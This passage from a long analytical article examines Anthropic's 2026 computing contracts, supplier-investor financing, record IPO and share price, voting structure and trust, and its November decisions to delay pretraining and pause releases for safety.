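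The third quarter, when Anthropic had to rent at short notice, fits this description. The contracts it has signed since Amodei's talk are harder to judge. Anthropic can afford them only if its revenue more than doubles, so it must think that even its low scenario includes years of strong growth. It doesn't seem to have published that scenario, so outsiders can't check whether it is cautious.

Signing a contract also doesn't guarantee that the capacity arrives. Anthropic warned in the amendment that some suppliers rely on outside financing and might deliver late, charge more or not deliver at all. For example, $34.9 billion of the Lambda contract ends if Lambda can't lease its building. The risk is even greater with Nscale, whose contract with Anthropic is worth about 23 times its own revenue each year. Musk wrote in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend entirely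 on AI data centers. Musk isn't neutral, since SpaceX competes with those companies, but a credit shortage would affect the suppliers that Anthropic expects to replace SpaceX.

### Suppliers who are also investors

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's suppliers, shareholders and resellers, and so is Microsoft on a smaller scale. All three also use Claude and offer AI products that compete with it.

The investments and the computing contracts are closely connected:

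| Company | Bought in 2026 | Further financing | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | about $10 billion of shares | up to $20 billion | Targets for Anthropic's revenue, and terms in some computing contracts |
| Amazon | about $5 billion of shares | up to $15 billion | Milestones for computing capacity, $5 billion at a time |
| Broadcom | | up to $42 billion of loans | Only for rent that Anthropic owes Broadcom |

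Google's and Amazon's shares have no votes. The agreements cap Google's stake at 14.99% and Amazon's at 12%, though each investor can waive its own cap. Amazon also holds $6.2 billion of older loans, apparently part of the convertible notes behind Anthropic's net loss. According to Zinner, Amazon can recover that money by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements.

Broadcom's loans are the most direct case of a supplier financing its customer. Anthropic gives Broadcom a note instead of paying the rent in cash. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that Broadcom adds the 9% annual interest to the debt every quarter. A note for $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years. Anthropic has plenty of cash that presumably earns less than 9%, so it has little reason to use this credit unless it runs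 short of cash.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Investments Add to Fears About Circular AI Deals* (2025) shows that critics were uneasy about such arrangements well before the filing. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a startup, which spends it all on the cloud company's services. The cloud company gets its cash back, reports $10 billion in revenue and still owns the shares. Its investors see strong demand, although no outside customer has paid for anything.

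Tech Policy Press' *What Regulators Should Do About the AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop* argues that this makes part of the demand for computing artificial. It cites a January 2025 US Federal Trade Commission report that covered Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon. AI Now Institute's *Investigate Circular Spending Deals Across the AI Supply Chain* calls on federal authorities to distinguish sound investment from "round-tripping", sham trades that inflate a company's results.

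The economist Baker (2026) makes a more moderate criticism in *Circular Financing Doesn't End with Nvidia*. Baker accepts the main defense of these deals, that there is nothing wrong with investing in a promising startup that is also a customer. But Baker adds that much of the money Anthropic spends with Amazon and Google comes from those two companies, either directly or through other investors reassured by their backing.

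That was true of 2025, when Anthropic spent more on computing than it earned and investors had to pay the difference. It is less true of 2026, because Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first nine months, so it could pay its computing bills without new investment. The planned financing is also small compared with the contracts. Amazon's and Google's share purchases this year, plus everything they may still provide, total $50 billion, about 22% of the $231 billion Anthropic must pay them.

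The investments also don't inflate Anthropic's own sales. Money from selling shares isn't revenue, so none of it is in the $65 billion run rate. The run rate does include sales that Amazon and Google make as resellers, but outside customers pay for those. Only Amazon's and Google's own use of Claude, at most a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, is circular. The critics' argument is therefore mainly about how to read the cloud companies' results. Anthropic's contract makes up about 19% of the roughly $578 billion that customers have promised to spend with Amazon's cloud business.

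If Anthropic's sales fell short, the conditions on its financing would make money scarcer or more expensive just as the minimum payments became hard to meet. Google can delay its money if Anthropic misses the revenue targets, and the interest on new Broadcom notes rises to 13% while Anthropic is in breach of the agreement. Anthropic has so far exceeded Google's targets and had not drawn any of the $20 billion by the end of June.

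## From the draft filing to the largest share offering on record

In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time and raised more money than any company had in an initial public offering. The offering and a private sale of shares to seven technology companies together brought in about $117.6 billion before fees, enough to cover roughly the first 17 months of the computing payments Anthropic had committed to. Trading began less than six months after the confidential draft filing.

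| Date in 2026 | Step | What the public learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June | Confidential draft S-1 | That a draft existed |
| July and August | Meetings with prospective investors | Leaked figures, including the $65 billion run rate |
| 26 October | Public S-1 | Accounts to the end of June, main contracts, risks |
| 2 November | First amendment | Third-quarter results, total commitments |
| 10 November | Second amendment | Price range of $70 to $78, run rate of about $81 billion |
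| 18 November | Pricing | $83 a share |
| 19 November | First day of trading | What other investors would pay |

### The confidential months

Anthropic published its short announcement of 1 June under Rule 135, which lets a company give a few basic facts about a planned offering without promoting the shares. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* pointed out that the announcement set no timetable and did not commit Anthropic to selling any shares. *Anthropic files for IPO before OpenAI amid race to the public markets* (Kopack, 2026) reported that the announcement came earlier than expected. Some analysts thought that going public before OpenAI could be decisive, because there might not be enough investor demand for two such large offerings at once.

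A confidential filing lets a company settle the SEC's questions about its accounts before competitors, customers and reporters can read the accounts. If the company gives up on the offering, the draft can stay secret. The public could not see Anthropic's full accounts, the terms of its computing contracts or the share of its sales that came through cloud platforms.

US rules allow a company to show figures to professional investors while its draft filing is still confidential, to find out whether they would buy shares and at what price. But if the company publicizes good news during this time, the SEC may treat that as promoting the shares too early. Anthropic could therefore give its July run rate to many investors, but had a reason not to announce it.

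Anthropic had announced its May run rate only days before submitting the draft (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Existing shareholders benefited from good news, which may be one reason the August leaks were about sales and adjusted profit rather than the net loss.

Reports that summer also mentioned a valuation near $2 trillion and an offering larger than SpaceX's, which had set the record in June. *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026) cites the Financial Times for the $2 trillion that investors expected.

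### From the public filing to a price of $83

A company must make its S-1 public at least 15 days before its roadshow, the series of presentations in which executives pitch the shares to investors. Anthropic began its roadshow on 10 November, 15 days after the public filing. In between, it completed the document with the two amendments.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Sets a $70 to $78 Price Range* (2026) relays a Reuters report that an Anthropic representative emailed bankers terms on 9 November of about 866.7 million shares at $70 to $80. A second email then said the pricing figures were incorrect. The next day's filing offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78. At the top of each range, the offering would have raised $64.35 billion under the filing, compared with $69.3 billion under the emailed terms.

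Even the top of the price range valued Anthropic at only $1.4 trillion (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sets IPO range valuing it at up to $1.4 trillion*). AI stocks were falling because investors feared stricter regulation after the Democrats' midterm gains, and the chipmaker Nvidia was investigating its chief executive. By the day Anthropic priced its shares, the Nasdaq 100, an index of large Nasdaq-listed companies, had fallen 13% since early October.

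A 13% fall would reduce $2 trillion to $1.74 trillion. The general decline therefore explains about half of the gap between the $2 trillion hoped for in the summer and the final valuation of about $1.5 trillion, although AI stocks may have fallen further than the index. Slower growth in the third quarter probably explains some of the rest, and $2 trillion may also have been too high an estimate from the start.

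Demand was nevertheless strong. By Sunday 15 November, investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering, Dina reports. That overstates how many they wanted, since investors who expect to receive only part of an order often ask for more. But the orders allowed Anthropic to raise the price and the number of shares. On 17 November it was already steering investors toward the top of the price range or above, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO set to price at the top of its range* (2026).

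The next evening, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each. The SEC declared the registration effective the same day, which allowed the sale to go ahead but was not a judgment on whether the shares were worth buying.

The bankers also had an option to buy another 147 million shares at the same price. They used all of it, as Anthropic (2026) announced when the sale closed on 20 November. The amount raised therefore depends on what one includes:

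| What the total includes | Shares | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Original plan at $78 | 825 million | $64.35 billion |
| Offering as priced at $83 | 980 million | $81.3 billion |
| Offering with the bankers' extra shares | 1,127 million | $93.5 billion |
| Offering, extra shares and private sale | 1,440 million | $119.5 billion |

Most of the increase from $64.35 billion to $81.3 billion came from selling more shares. The additional 155 million shares brought in $12.9 billion, and the extra $5 on each of the original 825 million brought in $4.1 billion.

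Other totals from that week are also correct, but they count different parts of the offering. Oreskovic's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (2026) gives $79.4 billion, which is Anthropic's part of the $81.3 billion. The other $2 billion went to the seven co-founders, who sold nearly 3.4 million shares each, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). That was about $280 million per founder.

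The buyers in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and a subsidiary of the chipmaker TSMC. They paid the public price for non-voting shares. Several of them also supply Anthropic.

### A larger offering than SpaceX's, at a lower valuation

An offering can be larger because the company sells more stock or because the whole company is worth more. Anthropic beat SpaceX only in the amount of stock it sold:

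| | Anthropic | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Raised at pricing | $81.3 billion | $75 billion |
| Raised with the bankers' extra shares | $93.5 billion | $86.2 billion |
| Valuation at the offer price | about $1.5 trillion | about $1.77 trillion |
| Value of stock sold at pricing, as a share of the valuation | 5.4% | 4.2% |

Dina reports the amounts SpaceX raised, and Oreskovic reports its valuation, which is consistent with the roughly $1.75 trillion that Nolan says SpaceX had sought. Anthropic raised about 8% more than SpaceX at a valuation about 15% lower, because it sold a larger share of the company.

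*Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) gives a record total of $107.3 billion, which includes a $26 billion private sale. The remaining $81.3 billion is a fairer figure to compare with SpaceX's $75 billion.

The valuation also depends on which shares are counted. Bot Mutiny compared published valuations at the top of the price range and found figures from $1.02 trillion to $1.45 trillion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Sets Preliminary $70-to-$78 IPO Range, Targets $1.02 Trillion Valuation* (2026) used the lowest figure, which matches the roughly 13.1 billion shares that would exist after the offering. Bot Mutiny added 2.8 billion shares that employees could receive through options and stock awards, and arrived at $1.24 trillion. ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) put the valuation at about $1.3 trillion.

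Nolan's $1.4 trillion is a fully diluted valuation, which multiplies the share price by all shares, including those that options and convertible securities would create. It implies nearly 18 billion shares, as does the Financial Times's figure of $1.49 trillion at $83 a share. The source of the last 2 billion shares is unclear, but they likely come from the private sale and convertible securities. A fully diluted valuation is more useful to a buyer because each new share reduces the buyer's portion of future profits.

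If SpaceX's $1.77 trillion excludes such future shares, the comparable figure for Anthropic is about $1.1 trillion, and the gap between the companies is much wider.

### How the run rate entered the price

Reuters reported in August that Anthropic's valuation depended on its forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028. Companies rarely include such forecasts in an IPO prospectus, partly because US law gives them little protection if investors sue over a forecast that proved wrong. Investors can't check the 2028 figure, but they can compare it with the run rate, which annualizes current sales.

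Each new run rate made the same forecast easier to believe because it lowered the growth needed to reach it. To reach an annual pace of $195 billion, in the middle of the forecast range, by the middle of 2028, Anthropic's sales would have to grow nearly 6% a month from May's run rate of $47 billion, just under 5% from July's $65 billion, or a little over 4% from October's $81 billion.

Investors also compare valuations directly with the run rate. In May they valued Anthropic at $965 billion, or 20.5 times its run rate. At the offering price, they valued it at about 18.5 times its October run rate. Relative to the run rate, the shares had become 10% cheaper, although the valuation had risen by more than half.

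The result depends heavily on the measure of revenue. For the valuation of $1.5 trillion, the possibilities are:

| Revenue measure | Revenue | Valuation divided by it |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve months to September 2026 | $35.3 billion | 42.5 |
| Third-quarter revenue × 4 | $67.8 billion | 22.1 |
| Run rate, end of September | about $71 billion | 21.1 |
| Run rate, end of October | about $81 billion | 18.5 |
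| Forecast for 2028 | $190–200 billion | 7.5–7.9 |

One strong month lowered the run-rate multiple from 21.1 to 18.5. Anthropic published the October figure on the day it began marketing the shares, so investors used the most favorable multiple based on actual sales.

Such multiples leave out growth, so they mislead when growth changes fast. Suppose two companies each have a run rate of $10 billion and a valuation of $200 billion, or 20 times run rate. One grows 13% a month, about Anthropic's pace in early summer, and the other grows 4.5% a month, Anthropic's pace in August and September. After six months, their run rates are about $20.8 billion and $13 billion. If neither valuation has changed, the first company is now valued at less than 10 times its run rate and the second at more than 15 times.

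Investors who bought into Anthropic in May paid 20.5 times its run rate at the time, but only 14.8 times its run rate in late July. Those who bought in November could not expect their multiple to fall as quickly, because the run rate grew by an average of about 7.6% a month between the end of July and the end of October, compared with 11% to 17% between May and July. They paid a slightly lower multiple than the May investors for much slower growth, so the November price was arguably higher.

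Cash also affects the comparison. By Mowshowitz's calculation, Anthropic still had about $131 billion of the money it had raised before the offering. The offering brought that to almost $250 billion, a sixth of its valuation. Excluding that cash, investors were paying about 15 times the run rate for the business.

### The share price since the listing

The valuations in the table below assume the same nearly 18 billion shares throughout.

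| Date | Share price | Fully diluted valuation | Divided by October's run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 November, offer price | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion | 18 |
| 19 November, opening | $111.50 | $2.00 trillion | 25 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.74 trillion | 22 |
| 20 November, close | $88.65 | $1.59 trillion | 20 |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion | 16 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.91 trillion | 24 |
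| 3 December, close | about $121 | $2.17 trillion | 27 |

The valuation thus reached the $2 trillion discussed over the summer in the first trades. The stock then fell close to $97 within about half an hour, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). It closed 13% below its opening price. The Nasdaq Composite, a broader index of the exchange's stocks, fell 2.3% that day.

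At the first close, the shares Anthropic had sold were worth $15.6 billion more than it had received for them, which suggests it could have charged more. But the stock lost another 8.77% the next day, as webindia123's *Anthropic shares fall nearly 9% to USD 88.65* (2026) reported, and fell below the offer price the following week.

Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Fizzles While the Market Sizzles*, noted that Anthropic's shares fell that week while other AI stocks were surging on the return of Nvidia's chief executive. Moadel pointed to Anthropic's governance and the supply of its shares as possible reasons.

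The bankers' extra shares may also have played a part. Bankers commonly sell about 15% more shares than the basic offering contains, which leaves them owing shares to buyers. If the price falls below the offer price, they can buy the missing shares on the market, which supports the price. If it stays above, they buy them from the company at the offer price. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) explains that Anthropic's bankers had already bought theirs from the company by 20 November. When the stock fell below $83 a few days later, they no longer needed to buy any on the market.

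Anthropic's shares recovered even faster. They rose 10.98% on 27 November, their best day until then, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026). They rose another 15.86% the next trading day (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026)), closing at $106.45, according to a CNBC report summarized in AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026).

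On 3 December the stock rose 8.3% to a record close, according to *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026), a brief report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. An 8.3% rise from the previous day's $111.78 gives about $121. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) put the close at $119.68, but it appeared about three hours before the market closed.

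None of the explanations for the recovery involves new sales figures. AiSeek repeats a New York Post report that investors expected Anthropic to announce a discovery about encryption. The company published such research on 30 November, but it was theoretical and did not affect any system in use. Dario Amodei's proposal for a federal AI law coincided with an earlier rise, though EconoTimes cautions that this doesn't prove a connection.

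Investors may also have been buying in anticipation of a possible entry into the Nasdaq 100, since funds that track the index would then have to buy the stock. *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026), a German market report, treated it as imminent. EconoTimes wrote that nobody had confirmed the entry and that Nasdaq would name the new members on 11 December.

Anthropic's valuation rose by about $850 billion between its low and 3 December, although October's run rate was still the latest available. Only about 8% of its shares were available for trading, so a fairly small number of buyers and sellers could move the value of the whole company.

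### Whether the price was too high

The research firm New Constructs published the lowest estimate, valuing Anthropic at as little as $144 billion in October, Constantin reports. That is less than a tenth of the valuation at the offer price and only slightly more than the $131 billion Anthropic apparently still had from earlier fundraising, so the estimate implies that the business itself is worth almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with $6.6 billion of operating cash flow in nine months, though it could be right if the computing contracts outgrow sales.

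Other doubts concerned the supply of shares. In Moadel's *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (2026), the pessimists point to a $75 million sale of stock by Anthropic's finance chief and to the end of the lock-up, the period in which insiders may not sell. That sale is tiny next to a $93.5 billion offering, and executives sell shares for many reasons. The end of the lock-up is a more serious concern because many more shares could then reach the market. If the lock-up lasts 180 days from pricing, it ends in mid-May 2027. But investors already know this, so the current price should partly reflect it.

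Analysts were mostly optimistic. Moadel reports an average price target of $131.09 on 2 December, with 14 analysts recommending the stock, three neutral and none advising a sale. Dan Ives of Yorkville Ives & Co. expected $120 by year-end, according to AiSeek, and the stock passed that level on 3 December. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that demand for AI shares far exceeds supply, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). Altman had an interest in saying so because OpenAI plans to list its own shares in 2027.

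Opinions followed the share price closely. On 23 November, Moadel asked whether the stock was headed for $75 or even $50. Nine days later, the question was whether it would ever fall to $100 again.

Anthropic's revenue forecast for 2028 is a steadier basis for judging its valuation. For shareholders to earn 12% a year, the return PitchBook assumed, a company worth $1.5 trillion in November 2026 must be worth about $1.9 trillion at the end of 2028, almost 10 times the revenue forecast for that year. Starting from the 3 December price, it must be worth about $2.8 trillion, or 14 times that revenue.

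PitchBook thought a mature Anthropic could keep 30% to 35% of its revenue as free cash flow. At those margins, 14 times revenue is 40 to 47 times free cash flow. Investors usually pay that much only for a company they expect to keep growing quickly for years. To justify the offer price, Anthropic had to meet its forecast and then keep growing at a good pace. The December price is above even PitchBook's most optimistic valuation from June and leaves little room for a slowdown like the one in the third quarter.

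## Who controls the company, and what slowing down would cost it

The investors who bought Anthropic's shares in November cannot outvote its seven co-founders or choose most of its directors. Anthropic describes this unusual structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety, because it lets managers accept a loss that shareholders would reject. But Anthropic has also promised to buy roughly $900 billion of computing, which it can afford only if its sales keep growing.

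### Who has the votes

Anthropic has five classes of stock, and the public can buy only Class A, as Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Most of the power lies in two single shares that carry no right to profits:

| Class | Holder | Power | How the power can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | No end date |
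| F, a single share | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | Fewer than three co-founders remain in that company for 90 days |
| T, a single share | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No end date, but the rules can change |

Employees other than the co-founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters. Amazon, Google and other business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no votes except where the law requires them.

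Issuing more stock does not dilute the founders' 50.1% voting share, so Anthropic warned that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a stockholder vote. The exception is when no majority of the co-founders agrees on how to use that share. The founders' votes are then divided in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so Class A holders could decide the outcome.

The founders also have a lot of money at stake. Each owned about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave each with about $4 billion, but they would keep control through the Class F share.

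### If safety and revenue conflict

Suppose Anthropic has finished a new model, and its researchers want three more months of testing that would cost several billion dollars in sales. The executives would decide first, under the board's supervision. Two of those executives, Dario and Daniela Amodei, also sit on the board.

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against other interests and could defend a costly delay in court. They could also defend an early release by arguing that the model's benefits outweigh its risks. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion in how they balance these interests, and only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce that duty, not members of the public who fear the model. A Delaware company can also give up the status by changing its charter, which normally requires the approval of the board and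 a majority of stockholder votes. Unless Anthropic's charter requires more, the founders' share would decide the stockholder vote.

The trust could not order the three months of testing. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the S-1 gives the trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they can replace the directors they elect. The new directors could then replace the chief executive. This is a powerful threat, but it is poorly suited to settling a dispute about one release.

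The trust had four trustees and one empty seat when Anthropic filed:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, the former head of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

None of the trustees made a career in AI safety research. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also reads the filing as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees support them. If that is right, the trust is weakest when the whole company wants to go faster. It becomes stronger if the founders leave, because the Class F share lapses and the trust still elects most of the board.

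The founders' votes would matter little in the testing dispute, since they elect only the minority of directors that the trust does not choose. The votes matter more against outsiders. For example, the founders could vote down a takeover by a company that wanted to cut safety spending. Public shareholders who disliked the delay could complain, sell their stock or try to sue.

The structure therefore protects a decision to slow down much better than it can force one. Shareholders cannot stop the Amodeis from delaying a model. Only directors chosen by the trust could stop them from releasing it, and those directors would have to overrule the people who know the model best.

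### Safety as a business risk

Anthropic's filing lists risks to the business from both its safeguards, which may limit or delay its products, and its models, which may act in ways it did not intend. Mowshowitz titled one part of his commentary on the risk factors "We're Too Safety".

Dario Amodei gave an example of the first risk in an October post on X, which Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility*. He wrote that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes use their strictness to win customers.

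The filing's most striking safety passage concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for this. Anthropic meets it when one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought at the earlier pace, provided that AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase and the trend seems likely to produce even more acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of the warning:

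| Filing | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened |
| 2 November | This had already happened in the past, and Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, judging by expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Anthropic went from a general caution to a declaration in 15 days, and it made the declaration on the day it began marketing its shares. A day earlier, it had published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not think had met the threshold. That is consistent with the declaration, which was based on a forecast. But as Zinner points out, Anthropic did not tell investors which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

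METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI models, had already looked at the evidence, with access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for about 11 weeks. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani (2026) in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's researchers thought AI was responsible for much of the increase. However, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic said it could help other developers speed up.

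Once the threshold is met, Anthropic's policy calls for recording critical development work, watching for threats from insiders and from the AI systems themselves, and testing models more thoroughly, but it does not oblige the company to stop. The policy also contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The same warning is also good news for investors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, with Anthropic claiming that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The acceleration that triggers the safety policy is therefore also the source of the growth that Anthropic is offering investors.

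### The decisions of 30 November

Eleven days after the listing, Dario Amodei announced several steps to slow Anthropic down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also proposed a federal law that would require mandatory testing and let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic's own steps were these:

- It delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training.
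- It paused the general release of new frontier models, meaning its most capable ones, until the filters that detect misuse improve.
- For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable.

Anthropic plans to use the six-week delay to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as intended. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. Amodei wrote that no safety incident had caused the delay. Anthropic will extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

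Anthropic is also moving staff from the teams that make models more capable to work on alignment, security and safeguards. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that dozens of technical staff had already moved and more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were following. Anthropic had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

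Reassigning staff may slow the company more than delaying a training run. Research continues during the delay, so the model whose training starts in January can benefit from six more weeks of ideas and experiments. Researchers who have moved to other work no longer contribute to it in the same way.

### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, used a computer model to estimate the effect of these steps. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, about 6% of the delay, though the group thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

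The group expects more from the 14-day wait, if Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic adopted | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei recommends for the industry | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

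A waiting period has a larger effect because it applies to each new model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers continue working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. The two analyses agree, but any mistakes in the forecasting model would affect both.

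Amodei argued in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk, but none of these measures provides a delay nearly that long. Lifland's group favors a much longer pause, so it had reason to find Anthropic's steps too small, but it also praised the waiting period as a promising method.

The estimate of 2 to 3 days measures only how much later dangerous capabilities arrive. Anthropic said the delay was meant to make the next model more secure and better aligned. If it uses the six weeks well, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

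### What slowing down costs

Anthropic can afford a six-week delay. It would lose only some growth, because customers can keep buying its existing models. Sales grew by 4.5% a month in August and September. At that rate, pushing back all growth by six weeks would leave sales about 6% lower than without the delay, or about $6 billion lower on annual sales of $100 billion. The true cost is probably smaller, because much of the growth comes from customers using existing models more.

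The pause in releases could cost more, since it has no end date and has already delayed some launches. But the government's suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, which left Anthropic without its best models, had no clear effect on revenue.

If Anthropic stopped improving its models altogether, the computing contracts would become a serious burden. With sales steady at October's pace of $81 billion a year and non-computing costs steady at 27% of revenue, Anthropic would spend about $11 billion more than it earned in the year to September 2027. The shortfall would then be about $57 billion a year until the end of 2030. Including the money from its listing, Anthropic had almost $250 billion, enough to cover the whole period.

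Sales would hardly hold up that long while competitors kept improving. If they fell by half at once, the shortfall would be $40 billion in the first year and about $86 billion a year after that, and the money would run out in early 2030. Anthropic could survive a pause of a year or two, but would use up tens of billions of dollars that investors had just provided. Suppliers and lenders might also lose confidence long before the cash ran out.

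### Commercial pressure or independence

Critics can point out that Anthropic waits less time than Amodei recommends. *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times (2026), contrasts the company's 14-day wait with the recommended 60 to 90 days and attributes the gap to pressure from investors, who want models that keep pace with competitors'.

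Competition explains the gap equally well, because even without shareholders, Anthropic would lose the same ground to OpenAI and Google if it alone waited 60 days.

Mowshowitz finds a similar gap in the S-1. He thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because it wants to sound like a normal company. He also concludes that Anthropic will not slow down on its own beyond letting in outside evaluators. The November decisions went somewhat further than he expected, though a 14-day wait is a small step. A prospectus is also a poor guide to a company's intentions, because it is written partly with lawsuits in mind.

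Even if Anthropic's managers never face a hostile shareholder vote, they are under pressure to bring in money. The company pays its employees partly in shares, Google can withhold financing if revenue misses its targets, and computing bills rise every year until about 2030.

Amodei answers that commercial success makes safety work more influential. In what he calls a "Race to the Top", a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible, and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example therefore encourages others to race toward superintelligence as well, and that its safety standards are still far too low. Amodei concedes that the strategy also works to some extent for a company in second place, which weakens the case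 for staying in front.

Whether it makes sense for Anthropic to stop alone depends on what its competitors would do. In a LessWrong comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley illustrates this with invented odds. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic leads and 60% when someone else does, stopping alone makes a good outcome less likely. The argument fails if Anthropic is no safer than its competitors, or if its withdrawal would persuade them to slow down too. The argument may be right, but it is also convenient for a company with large bills to pay.

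Anthropic's record offers some support for Amodei. His October post listed nine decisions that he said had lost the company money or market position. In the clearest case, Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had better safeguards against cyberattacks. Amodei wrote that the company probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

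Yet Anthropic's revenue grew faster in those months than at any other time in 2026. The decision shows that Anthropic will give up some of its lead, but not that it will accept falling sales. It has not yet had to choose between taking a safety measure and being able to pay its computing bill.

The founders' voting power is also not evidence of how they will use it. Lichtenberg cites finance professor Jay Ritter's figure that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, and most of them presumably had no special interest in safety. Founder control protects whatever the founders want, including growth. The trust is the more unusual part of Anthropic's structure, and it has yet to show publicly that it would overrule management.

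### Evidence that could settle the argument

The first test will come in January. Another LessWrong commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the pause was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished one training run and been due for a gap before the next. Outside evaluators with access to records of how Anthropic used its chips in November and December could answer this without revealing any research secrets. If the company kept the chips busy making existing models more capable, it gave up little by pausing.

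It would also help to know what standard the next model must meet. If Anthropic published its security and alignment goals before January and then extended the delay because it had missed them, that would be good evidence that it puts safety first. Starting on schedule would be harder to interpret, because Anthropic might have met its goals.

*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes the pause as a way to let safety measures keep up with development. If Anthropic resumes releases soon after a competitor launches a better model, without showing that its filters have improved, commercial pressure is the more likely reason. If it keeps waiting while customers leave, it will be hard to argue that commercial pressure is driving the decision.

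A longer waiting period would be informative too, especially if Anthropic moved toward 60 days before any law required it. The strongest evidence would come from a quarter in which sales were falling, payments for computing were rising and a new model was finished but not yet safe enough to release.
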